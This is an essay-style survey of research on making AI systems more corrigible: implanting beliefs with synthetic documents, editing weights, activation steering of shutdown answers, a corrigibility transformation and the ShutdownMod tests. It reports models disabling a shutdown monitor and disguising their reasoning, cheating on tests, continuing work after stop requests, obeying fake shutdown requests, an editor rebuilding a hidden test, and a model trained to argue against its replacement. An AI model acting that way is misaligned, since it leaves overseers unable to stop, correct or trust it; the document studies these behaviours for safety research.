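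The model's access to evidence also differs. Llama never bakes a cake, so it won't discover from its own actions that 450°F is too hot. An AI that has been told its reasoning is usually wrong would keep seeing its reasoning succeed, and this evidence would challenge the belief more persistently than Claude did in four turns. Slocum and colleagues didn't test beliefs against this kind of evidence. A capable model might also find the claim as implausible as the false law of gravity, which would make it one of the hardest beliefs to implant.

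The doubt would also have to affect plans about any subject, whereas a fact about ovens matters only when ovens come up. Models trained on synthetic documents sometimes bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. Slocum and colleagues treat this as a fault and reduced it by mixing in web pages and putting a fixed label before each synthetic document. A developer who wanted the doubt to come up more widely could leave this uncorrected, but an AI that keeps mentioning its unreliability may still go ahead with its plans.

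The documents would also have to teach the AI when to lift the doubt. For example, they could teach that its plans about hospital wards are doubtful until a reviewer approves the reasoning behind them, and that its own successes are not grounds for lifting the doubt. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts. They note that safety work may also need interconnected systems of belief and beliefs about what is right, and that these cases are untested.

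A more modest belief might be easier to implant. The documents could teach the AI that it can't tell from its own reasoning whether people would approve of a plan. This may well be true, and getting sums right wouldn't be evidence against it, whereas the AI's own results would contradict a belief that its reasoning is usually wrong. The AI would then doubt its judgement about what people want but stay confident in its arithmetic. This would give up part of Ruthenis's design, which relies on the AI doubting all its reasoning, including its reasoning about when to ask.

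## Can a reasoning habit be changed by editing a few weights?

Believing that its plans are often unsound would do little for the hospital AI unless it also had the habit of acting on that belief. When Shapira and colleagues weakened one reasoning habit by setting 1,000 weights to zero, they also weakened a useful one. In November 2026, several teams instead had a language model inspect the weights, choose what to change, and write the edit.

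### Weakening a direction in the weights that write it

Steering is temporary, but researchers can get a lasting effect by changing the weights that write the direction in the first place. In a feed-forward layer, each column of the second matrix, W, belongs to one neuron and holds the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. Suppose some of these columns point partly along a direction u, of length 1, that keeps the model reconsidering its work. The edit

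W′ = W − αu(uᵀW)

measures how far each column points along u and subtracts α times that amount. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives

uᵀW′ = (1 − α)uᵀW,

so the part of each column along u is multiplied by 1 − α, and the part at right angles to u stays the same. Take u = (1, 0) and a neuron that writes (2, 3). With α = 0.5 the neuron writes (1, 3), and with α = 1 it writes (0, 3), which has nothing along u. With α = 6 it writes (−10, 3), so it pushes five times as hard in the opposite direction.

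A steering vector usually adds the same amount at every token, whereas this edit has an effect only when the neurons are active. The edit also doesn't prevent other layers from writing along u.

Larger values of α do more damage to features that overlap with u. If a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of c with u, the edited neurons write that feature at 1 − αc² times its former strength. For c = 0.3, the feature keeps 91 per cent of its strength when α = 1 but only 46 per cent when α = 6.

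### An edit that stopped a model from looping

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post about giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks. Weight-space programming is their term for reading, repairing and writing a network's weights without gradient training. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists their eight experiments, which include naming the game a small network had learned to play and writing a network that plays Go. The experiment closest to Ruthenis's problem concerned a reasoning habit.

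When Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 873 million parameters, thinks before answering, it tends to get stuck in a loop of reconsidering until it runs out of tokens. Astra had practice problems, a Python session for analysing the weights, and a budget of 50 forward passes, which are requests to run the model. It traced the loops to one direction written by the feed-forward parts of layers 15 and 19. In each of these layers, it changed the columns of 64 neurons. Each column has 1,024 weights, so Astra changed 131,072 weights in total, about 0.015 per cent of the model.

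On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model's score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and the share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93 to 33.1 per cent. Scores also rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Astra had no such success with Gemma 3 270M. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Self-WSP* that this may be because Gemma 3 270M rarely repeats itself.

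Two teams have since run their own tests of the edited Qwen model, and the main result holds up. Ling and colleagues measured 49.5 per cent on MATH-500. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, measured 52.1 per cent, counting only finished answers.

Syed also compared the edited weights with the originals and found that the change has the form given above with α = 6. Astra had therefore reversed and amplified what the 64 neurons write along the direction, although the edit is usually described as removing the direction. Before the edit, those neurons wrote 40 to 56 per cent more along it when the model was looping than when it finished, which is reasonable evidence that the direction is related to looping. But an edit this strong could easily disturb other things the neurons do, and the MIT study didn't compare it with random edits of the same size.

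### What the edit repaired

The gain is so large mainly because the loops were so damaging. Syed found that Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 41.0 per cent on MATH-500 with its thinking switched off, so thinking had been making it far worse. Astra's edit raises the score to roughly ten points above that, although the settings differ too much for an exact comparison. According to Ling and colleagues, the original model fails to finish about 90 per cent of its answers, and almost every answer that an edit corrected was one the original had never finished. Takehi and colleagues similarly say their edit lets the model "finish answers it could already work out".

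The original model already seems to have been able to recognise a finished solution, but it rarely reached one. Syed trained a different edit with gradients and gave the original model the edited version's completed reasoning. In 94 per cent of cases, the original model gave stopping a probability above 50 per cent at the point where the edited version had stopped.

Other editors repaired the same fault in other parts of the model. Kundu gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5, which rescaled the final normalisation step to make the choice of next token more random. Claude also adjusted the scores of "Wait" and the end-of-thinking marker, but did not change the middle layers. With 50 forward passes, the MATH-500 score rose from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent. The extra randomness alone accounted for about a third of the gain. On Gemma 3 270M, Claude's edit had no clear effect, changing the score by −0.8 points.

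Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ruled out edits to the output layer and final normalisation because they wanted repairs based on a diagnosis. In their best run, Astra changed one neuron's column of weights in the last layer. Ling and colleagues had Qwen3.5-0.8B edit itself, and one version improved after it changed 16 numbers that control how quickly its first layer forgets earlier text.

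The table compares these repairs. All allowed 32,768 tokens per answer except the gradient-trained edit, which allowed 4,096.

| Editor | Where it made the change | Weights changed | MATH-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, MIT study | Layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 7.9 → 48.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one neuron | Last layer | 1,023 | 8.4 → 37.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Output | not comparable | 6.7 → 58.1 |
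| Qwen, editing itself | First layer | 16 | 7.0 → 24.2 |
| Gradient training | Mostly first three layers | 1,398 | 15.4 → 42.9 |

As with edited facts, a successful repair is therefore weak evidence of where the loops came from. Syed's controls support this. When he trained 1,398 weights at random positions, the score reached only 16.3 per cent, so location mattered for an edit of that size. But when he trained 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra changed, random positions did almost as well as chosen ones (43.4 per cent against 45.5).

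The repairs also change the model's reasoning in different ways. Syed's works mostly by adding nearly the same vector at every token. His edited models stop early, so with a limit of 4,096 tokens and the MIT sampling settings, his 1,398-weight edit scores 39.5 per cent and Astra's scores 6.7. With 32,768 tokens, Astra's scores 52.1 per cent and Syed's 45.7. Astra's finished answers are right 76.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.2 per cent for Syed's. Adding a larger version of Syed's edit at half strength to Astra's raised the score to 62.2 per cent. Checking only whether the loops had stopped would not show that Syed's edited model stops reasoning sooner than Astra's.

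### Fewer doubts or better doubts?

The edit to a single neuron bears directly on Ruthenis's proposal, because it works by suppressing the language of doubt. Every word has a vector that the network uses to score it as the next word. Astra averaged the vectors for "Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", and subtracted the average for eight words that move an argument forward, such as "Therefore" and "Next". After rescaling, this gave a direction u from progress towards doubt. It then subtracted u from the column of neuron 507. The layer's output therefore changes by

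−a·u,

where a is the neuron's activation. The more active the neuron, the more the edit favours words of progress over words of doubt.

Hu and colleagues report the controls Astra ran on 48 practice problems, with answers limited to 8,192 tokens. The original model solved 6 problems and the edited one solved 20. The model solved 4 with the neuron silenced and 10 with a random direction of the same size. The direction therefore matters, though the test was small and used only one random direction. On 1,152 fresh practice questions, the edit raised the number of correct answers from 126 to 484, and only 19 answers went from right to wrong.

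Astra also tested the edit in reverse at half strength, which pushes the model towards doubt, and the model solved none of the 48 problems. The study doesn't report how those answers failed, but more words of doubt didn't lead to better checking.

A good reasoning policy keeps the checks that catch errors and drops the rest. Astra used examples of useful and repetitive checking to test whether its edit could distinguish between them, and recorded "imperfect selectivity" in its log. It then added a second edit meant to make useful checks more likely. With the full token limit, this reduced the number of problems solved from 28 of 48 to 17, or to 25 when the second edit was weaker, so Astra dropped it. Astra could reduce the model's habit of reconsidering but couldn't improve its judgement about when to do so.

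### Sixteen attempts on two models

Hu and colleagues used Astra as the editor in sixteen editing searches across seven benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen3.5. Three of the searches targeted maths in the 0.8B model, and they raised its MATH-500 score by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. All three changed the same matrix, but the second and third each altered over a million weights. One successful search is therefore a poor guide to the results of the next.

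In six of the sixteen searches, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm that any edit helped. This caution was justified, since a maths edit to the 9B model gained 29.69 points on one batch of practice problems but lost 0.35 points on MATH-500. The edits Astra kept for the 9B model gained between 1.5 and 3 points. That model scored 97.70 per cent on MATH-500 before editing, so it had no large fault of this kind to remove.

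The results on other benchmarks also suggest that most of the small model's gains came from one repair. The single-neuron maths edit raised its score on SciBench, a set of science problems, by 20.10 points, compared with 17.11 for an edit designed for SciBench. The maths edit also added 12.18 points on IFEval, but it didn't help with scientific coding, where the model scored zero before and after. This pattern makes sense if loops had been spoiling answers on many subjects and the coding tasks were too hard for the model.

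### Does the editor understand the weights?

An editor that understands a network might repair faults nobody has seen before, but one that only tries plausible changes and keeps the ones that score higher needs a good way to score them.

Ling and colleagues' self-editing experiment shows how much the second approach can achieve. Qwen3.5-0.8B proposed edits, and a fixed program kept those that improved its results on practice questions. The best version reached 62.2 per cent on GSM8K, up from 11.8. One of the model's explanations for its edits was only "The cost of one chair is $11." In another, for a successful edit, the model said it was undoing an accidental multiplication by about −1.98, but the edit multiplied the weights by that number again.

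The team then replaced the model with a program that picked edits at random. On GSM8K, under the same rules, the best random search reached 32.8 per cent and the best self-edited model reached 31.9 per cent. On MATH-500, random search with an equal budget found nothing, while self-editing reached 17.3 per cent. So the model's proposals were somewhat better than chance, even though its explanations were often nonsense. Astra had also published a simpler edit, which silences 256 columns of an attention matrix. This edit did no better than the best of several hundred single random edits, but Astra's main edit did far better than anything random search found.

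More capable editors read some things correctly. In Kundu's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. It also found the attention heads that copy earlier text in all 15 attempts on three small language models. But in all 15 it said the training text was English, which was true of only one of the three. It did better at spotting a behavioural tendency. Given pairs of Gemma models, one trained to be honest and one to be sycophantic, it identified the sycophantic one from the weights in all six attempts. Astra had failed all four attempts in the MIT study, though it succeeded when it could look at attention patterns.

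*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tests more sharply whether such readings come from the weights or from guesses about familiar datasets. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of vehicles and animals, Claude named the dataset and correctly split the ten outputs into two groups. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the right groups but named the classes in their usual order, so the names were wrong. It also mistook a classifier of satellite images for one that recognises animals, and labelled as "frog" an output whose main feature responded most to trees.

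Most of these were single runs, and Ahmed didn't test editing. But Claude found real structure in the numbers and then gave it a meaning they didn't support, which would be a serious failure for anyone looking for self-doubt in an unfamiliar model. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) raises the related concern that all the approaches it reviews still rely on a language model to write the editing or monitoring code.

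*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five models on 42 tasks under tighter rules. The models worked in an isolated environment, could run the target network only in limited ways, and lost marks for damaging its other abilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744 for reading networks and 0.829 for writing small ones from scratch, but only 0.404 for repairs. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.571 for repairs, but it skipped the four tasks about reasoning loops. Opus scored above zero on three of those four, Sonnet 5.5 on one, and the other models on none. These scores are lower bounds, because the benchmark gave zero to any run with a suspected rule violation until a person had reviewed it.

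WeightBench also tested whether editors could tell a blocked skill from one the network never learned. A small edit can unblock a skill but has little chance of adding a missing one. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly the same as random guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260.

### Adding a habit

Ruthenis needs edits that give the AI the habit of asking, as well as edits that remove a fault. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) studies edits that add an ability. The researchers gave four leading models sixteen examples of a simple task, such as turning a word into its opposite, and had them edit Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it would do the task with no examples in its prompt.

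In most runs, the editor measured how sixteen examples in the prompt shifted the model's activations, then wrote that shift into the weights. The neatest edits rewrote a few nearly inactive neurons. The incoming weights made each neuron respond to the layout of the test prompt, and the outgoing weights made it add the shift. A corrigibility edit would need a similar design, with a detector that triggers a response in the right situation.

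Across six tasks, the finished edits averaged between 88.5 and 93.0 per cent, compared with 86.5 to 88.2 per cent for ordinary training on the same examples and about 89 per cent for leaving the examples in the prompt. The editors had an advantage because they already knew the tasks and often wrote extra examples. When they could use only the sixteen examples they were given, Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.8 per cent and Astra 81.0, both below ordinary training. Some runs never finished, and counting those lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 90.4 to 80.5 per cent.

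The detector was the weak point because it responded mostly to the prompt's layout. Its average activation was 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and 0 on ordinary text. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, edits by Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 13 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for a trained edit of similar form and 89 per cent for the unedited model with examples. Showing Claude four wordings and telling it that it would be scored on them raised the average across the four from 32 to 78 per cent, but the score on five other wordings was 20.9 per cent.

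In that case, the hospital AI would consult people about plans laid out like the ones in the editor's examples and carry out the rest without asking.

One experiment did change a reasoning habit. Qwen2.5-1.5B usually does better at school maths if the prompt tells it to think step by step. Editors used sixteen worked solutions, with no mention of reasoning, to change the weights so that the model reasoned without being told to. Its score rose from 40.8 to 59.1 per cent, compared with 59.0 per cent when the prompt includes the instruction. One edit shifted the activations in nearly the same direction as the instruction does, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. So a weight edit can make a reasoning habit the default, at least when the model already has the habit and a short phrase can trigger it.

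An editor can also raise its score without changing the intended behaviour. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model editing a 1.5B maths model that solves differential equations. The score was BLEU, which rewards notation that matches a reference answer. The edits raised it by 24 to 32 per cent on one type of equation and roughly doubled it on another, but when the experimenters substituted the solutions back into the equations, they found no increase in the share that were correct. The maths model had learned to write its formulas in the reference style. Similarly, an editor scored on how often an AI asks for feedback could produce an AI that asks for feedback and ignores it.

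The same editor did better when the score measured the real goal. On sorting comments by emotion, it raised the score from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard procedures achieved much of this gain once Koltcov and colleagues specified where to edit and what form the edit should take, so the language model's main contribution was choosing the place and the form.

### Splitting weights apart and adding them together

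Two other approaches start from the weights without asking a language model to interpret them. Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's matrices into simple pieces that each do one job. It writes a matrix as a sum,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … ,

in which piece number i responds to the pattern vᵢ in its input and writes uᵢ. There are endless ways to write such a sum. Training selects one where the pieces add up to the original matrix but the network needs only a few of them on any given input. A sparse autoencoder does something similar for activations. Decomposing the weights has the advantage that each piece is already something a researcher can edit.

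If one piece made the model reopen finished solutions, researchers could weaken it by subtracting a fraction of uᵢvᵢᵀ from the weights. They could also check beforehand how often the network depends on that piece for other purposes, which would give some warning of side effects. The early demonstrations, in 2025, used toy networks whose workings the researchers largely knew already. A habit such as consulting people might also involve many pieces in many layers, and the decomposition would then list the pieces without showing how they are coordinated.

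Weight arithmetic requires even less understanding. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues described it in 2023 under the name task arithmetic. Researchers fine-tune a copy of a model to have some habit, subtract the original weights, and treat the difference as a portable version of the habit:

θ′ = θ + λ(θ_tuned − θ).

Here θ stands for all the original weights. A positive λ adds the habit and a negative λ pushes the model away from it.

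The difference also contains everything else the copy learned. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.56 in a copy trained to ask people about hospital plans. Part of that 0.06 may come from reading about hospitals. If a second copy, trained on the same plans but without the questions, has a weight of 0.53, then subtracting the second copy's weight from the first's leaves 0.03 for the asking. This removes what both copies learned, but it can't separate real deference from a habit of writing questions, because the two would look the same in the training examples.

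Weight arithmetic usually changes most of the weights, so it lacks the precision that Ruthenis wanted. It also leaves the hard part to fine-tuning, because researchers must first train one copy of the model to have the right policy before they have a weight difference to add.

### When the model is as capable as its editor

In the MIT study, one of the most capable models available edited one of the least capable. Ruthenis would edit an AI that has only just become generally intelligent, when no more capable AI exists to edit it. The editor would have to be people with weaker tools or a copy of the AI itself.

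A model can edit itself in a limited sense. Besides the experiment with Qwen3.5-0.8B, Ling and colleagues cite work by Jiajun Fan and others in which a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-27B edited the model and improved its maths. So an editor needn't be more capable than its target when the edits can be checked against an answer key. For Ruthenis, though, the copy would share the original's questionable judgement, and people would be trusting it to decide what counts as an improvement.

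In Skianis and Likas's study, one of the open-weight editors read the files that defined the tasks and rebuilt the hidden test from them, which is some reason for caution about editors. The experimenters discarded that run and isolated the later ones. They could detect the problem because they knew exactly what the editor was supposed to see. An editor working on a model's deference to people would have far more opportunity to pursue something other than its instructions.

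The loops were also unusually easy to target. They spoiled about nine in ten answers, anyone could see them in the text, and the model had most of the skill it needed once they were gone. An AI that fails to defer may have no visible fault, since its plans can work well. To correct this, researchers would first need a large set of cases where they know the AI should have asked, including some where it was confident and its reasoning was sound.

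Whether a small edit could work depends partly on what the AI can already do. Current models can ask questions and accept corrections, so making them do so more often may only require bringing out an existing habit, as with step-by-step reasoning. But possibly no model has learned to doubt its own judgement after a long run of successes and let only people settle the doubt. Even for ordinary skills, WeightBench's editors couldn't reliably tell whether a model had an unused skill or had never learned it.

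## Has anyone edited a model to make it more corrigible?

A few researchers have changed how models answer questions about being modified or shut down, mostly by steering. In an early example, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried to strengthen and weaken seven behaviours, including corrigibility, in Meta's open-weight model Llama 2.

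### A direction for consenting to change

Their corrigibility questions each had two possible answers. One question asked whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. The researchers ran the model twice on each question, once with the letter of the corrigible answer at the end and once with the other letter. They recorded the activations at that letter and used the average difference between the two runs as a steering vector. Because the question was the same both times, the subtraction removed most of what was unrelated to the choice.

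On 50 new questions, the 13-billion-parameter model originally gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. Instructing the model to be corrigible, without the vector, raised the average to 0.79, and combining the instruction with adding the vector raised it to 0.93.

The researchers also had the 7-billion-parameter model answer in its own words, and GPT-4 rated how corrigible the answers were on a scale from 1 to 10. Steering raised the average from 2.82 to 4.70, so the vector changed more than which letter the model chose on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on those questions had a larger effect, raising the average to 6.49. Stronger steering reduced the quality of the text.

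It is less clear that the vector represents corrigibility. In the slang example, the corrigible answer is also the agreeable one, so a general tendency to say yes could produce the same shift. Agreeing also had no consequences for the model, because nobody went on to change it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that this kind of steering is not always reliable and tends to work better when the activations for the two kinds of answer are clearly separated.

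### Four changed answers about shutdown

Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried to change a model's answers about shutdown without changing its other answers. This was the same model whose reasoning loops GPT-6 Astra had repaired. In half of the invented scenarios, the model chose between STOP, which accepts a shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running, whether that process was the model itself or another program. The other half were control tasks that didn't involve a shutdown. Every scenario appeared twice, with the A and B labels swapped, because models can favour a particular letter.

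Davaripour calculated which small change to the activations would most increase the score of KEEP relative to STOP. If h is the activation at layer 10 at the end of the prompt, and z is the score of an answer, that direction is the gradient

g = ∂(z_KEEP − z_STOP)/∂h.

Averaging the gradients from 24 training scenarios and scaling the result to length 1 gives a vector v. Steering with strength s then moves the activation the opposite way:

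h′ = h − s‖h‖v.

Several safeguards limit when this happens:

1. A classifier reads activations from three layers and estimates the probability that the prompt is about a shutdown. Below 0.45, the system doesn't steer.
2. If the model already prefers STOP, its answer stands.
3. If it prefers KEEP, the system tries five strengths from 0.01 to 0.20, starting with the weakest. It accepts the first that switches the answer to STOP, as long as the probability of KEEP falls and the model still gives nearly as much probability to the two valid answers as before.
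4. If no strength works, the original answer stands.

Davaripour chose this procedure from 160 candidates using 240 training scenarios, then tested it without changing it on 80 validation scenarios and 192 held-out ones. The table counts each order of a scenario's answers separately, except in the first row.

| Result | Validation | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown scenarios the classifier recognised | 34 of 40 | 72 of 96 |
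| KEEP changed to STOP, model's own shutdown | 2 of 20 | 2 of 33 |
| KEEP changed to STOP, another program's shutdown | 0 of 19 | 0 of 51 |
| Answers changed on control tasks | 0 of 80 | 0 of 192 |

Steering raised the share of STOP answers across all the held-out shutdown scenarios from 39.6 to 40.6 per cent. It worked in four cases, three of which needed the strongest steering. In all four, the model had already preferred STOP when the answers were in the other order, so steering worked only where the model's choice depended on the order.

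Steering might change a model's answer only when the two options have nearly equal scores. Suppose the strongest allowed step lowers KEEP's lead over STOP by 0.2 points. A lead of 0.1 would disappear, but a lead of 1 would shrink only to 0.8, and the answer would stay the same.

The safeguards also make some of the results less informative. The system accepts only changes from KEEP to STOP, so it couldn't have changed a STOP answer to KEEP. It also gets five attempts at each answer, and Davaripour notes that a fair comparison would give another method five as well. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that a random direction would have changed the same borderline answers.

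The greatest limitation for Ruthenis is that the system has to be given the letter that stands for STOP, and nobody will have labelled the deferential option in a hospital AI's plans. The study also measured only the model's next-token preference, so the model never had to stop anything.

### Editing a priority

A lasting edit would have to change how the model weighs an instruction to stop against the value of finishing its work. Ji (2026) tried something similar with promises in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* The model had to decide whether a community group should run the workshop it had promised or a different one that would help more people.

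In the main experiment, a small network read the descriptions and worked out how many people each workshop would help and how firmly the group had committed to it. A separate formula then scored each workshop as

n + w,

where n is the number of people and w depends on the commitment. Training had set w to about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge, and an unpromised workshop had a w of 0. Since the alternative never helped more than six extra people, commitments almost always won.

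Ji lowered the weight of an ordinary promise to 2.5 and that of a formal pledge to 4.5. An ordinary promise to help three people then scores 5.5, so it beats an unpromised workshop for five people but loses to one for six. Ji tested the edit with six separately trained readers and counted a choice only if the model made it with the options in both orders. The model chose the larger group in 100 per cent of the cases where the numbers should now outweigh an ordinary promise, and in 83.3 per cent of those where they should outweigh a formal pledge. Where the difference in numbers was too small to justify breaking a commitment, the model kept the commitment as often as before.

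The remaining errors with formal pledges occurred because some readers picked up a room number instead of the number of people. As a side effect of the edit, a formal pledge tied with an ordinary promise that would help two more people, because the new weights differ by exactly 2. In those ties, the model chose whichever came first.

An earlier experiment in the same study shows how an edit can pass a test for the wrong reason. The model had one column of weights for "Which option should the group choose?" and another for "Which option helps more people?" Copying the second column over the first raised the rate at which it chose the larger group from 0 to 100 per cent, and its factual answers stayed correct. But it now broke every promise in the test, even to help one extra person, because it had stopped weighing promises against benefits and simply picked the option that helped more people.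 Similarly, a corrigibility edit could make an AI pick the most deferential-sounding option from a list without changing what it does when it has no list to choose from.

Ji's successful edit was possible because Ji could tell from the model's design which two numbers to change. Ji has proposed a harder test, in which a separate editor would have to find the priority in a model that learned it from text. That test hasn't taken place because the models trained for it didn't learn the priorities reliably enough. In three attempts, none reached the required 90 per cent on every measure.

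### Subtracting incorrigible traits

An untested proposal from a contest on the shutdown problem would use weight arithmetic to make an AI more corrigible. Developers would first train a broadly capable model, stopping short of AGI. They would then list traits that make an AI incorrigible only in combination, such as situational awareness, power-seeking and persuasiveness. They would train a separate copy of the model to have each trait, then subtract each copy's weight changes from the original model to remove the traits. They might repeat this as training continued.

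The proposal is attractive because an AI trained to be corrigible might only pretend to be, whereas a corrigible AI has little reason to pretend to be power-hungry while developers measure that trait. It may also be easier to train a trait into a model than to train it out.

Researchers can already do something like the first step. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model to argue for being kept in operation by pointing to what its users would lose. The trait carried over from single replies to conversations of up to eight turns in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. In one scenario, the model was a university help-desk assistant that argued against being replaced but didn't refuse or deceive anyone.

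Subtracting such a trait could still fail. The changes might not combine as hoped, the model might become less competent, or it might relearn the traits as it became more capable. A single trait might also be enough to make an AI incorrigible. Ruthenis's AI also has to understand its own reasoning and the arrangement for human feedback, so removing its situational awareness could remove the knowledge it needs to defer.

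### Changing the goal or the training

*Corrigibility Transformation* leaves the network alone and changes the goal it receives. The agent first gets a free way to refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing one. Its reward for an action is then the value that the action would have had if it had refused updates, plus a small bonus, δ, if it accepts them:

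reward = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ (if it accepts).

Q is the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal. The agent receives Q when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and ignores later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal.

Suppose an agent has to cross a square where it may receive a shutdown signal, but it can detour to press a button that blocks the signal. The values below are invented, with δ = 0.1.

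| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent refuses shutdown, or presses the button if it can't refuse. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight and accepts shutdown. The bonus doesn't shrink as the agent learns more, so this approach avoids the problem of fully updated deference. But if the agent loses nothing by blocking the signal, it is indifferent between blocking it and leaving it alone. The agent could also do serious harm before anyone asks it to stop.

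In a small grid world, agents trained on the transformed goal usually blocked an unauthorised shutdown signal and accepted an authorised one. Agents trained in four other ways, including with rewards for accepting updates, almost never did both. In a second grid world, where the agent had to accept a change to its goal, a large reward for updates worked about as well as the transformation.

The transformation was also tested on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models had to write code for tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and said they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1.0 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3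 to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated about 92 per cent of the time. A corrigible AI with a bad goal should behave this way, pursuing the goal without interfering with the monitor. But the models were following a description in a prompt, so the result doesn't show that they had acquired a lasting disposition.

Training might produce a more corrigible model. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes several methods, including rewarding a formal measure of corrigibility and training the model against attempts to provoke incorrigible behaviour. AI systems might also find good training methods themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

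The agents had three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. Each method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each benchmark, so a method that achieved 40 per cent on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scored zero. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models and, with few exceptions, in simulated conversations. Methods optimised for a single benchmark didn't generalise in this way.

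Neither corrigibility nor shutdown was among the ten behaviours. The closest were power-seeking and concealing uncertainty. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents like these might be able to make a model more deferential, but someone would first have to supply several good tests of deference. The agents sometimes looked for shortcuts, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods as cheating.

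### Being told to stop in the middle of a task

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) developed a more realistic test of shutdown in *ShutdownMod*. They insert a request to stop into a recording of an AI agent's work and see whether a model stops, postpones, refuses, checks the request's digital signature, or carries on working. They tested seven models on 150 programming tasks and real developer sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, making 63,000 tests in total.

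Most models complied almost every time, but the exceptions show why a model's answer to a question about shutdown doesn't reliably predict what it will do. On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most of the models that failed to stop issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 treated an order to stop as a deadline: when it learned that it had nearly used up its budget and should stop, it wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

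The same model's compliance also changed over the course of a task. On command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 21.6 per cent of requests near the beginning and 2.9 per cent near the end, mainly because it treated later requests as less suspicious. On bug fixes, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. One stated reason for continuing late in a task was that it was nearly finished.

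A corrigible AI also has to obey only the right people. In another test, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and hid 32 fake shutdown requests in files and data that each model read while working. The correct response was to ignore them. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check (%) | Failed to stop, without it (%) | Stopped for a fake request (out of 32) |
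|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |

Without the check, the models that were best at obeying genuine requests were usually the easiest to fool with fake ones. Steering a model towards STOP whenever it reads about a shutdown could therefore make it obey more fake requests as well as more genuine ones.

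Even this test measures only what a model does after it receives a request, so an agent that had talked its operator out of sending one would get a perfect score. Nobody had edited the tested models for corrigibility either, so the results don't show how a steered or edited model would behave.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns that existing tests can't yet distinguish self-preservation in service of a goal from simpler patterns that the scenario triggers. The same doubt applies to deference. The edits to Llama 2 and Qwen changed answers, and Ji changed a priority unrelated to deference, so none of this work shows a disposition to defer. The grid-world agents come closest, because they accepted shutdown while pursuing a goal of their own. But they learned to do this through training, in a world of a few squares where the designers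 had already specified which signals to obey.

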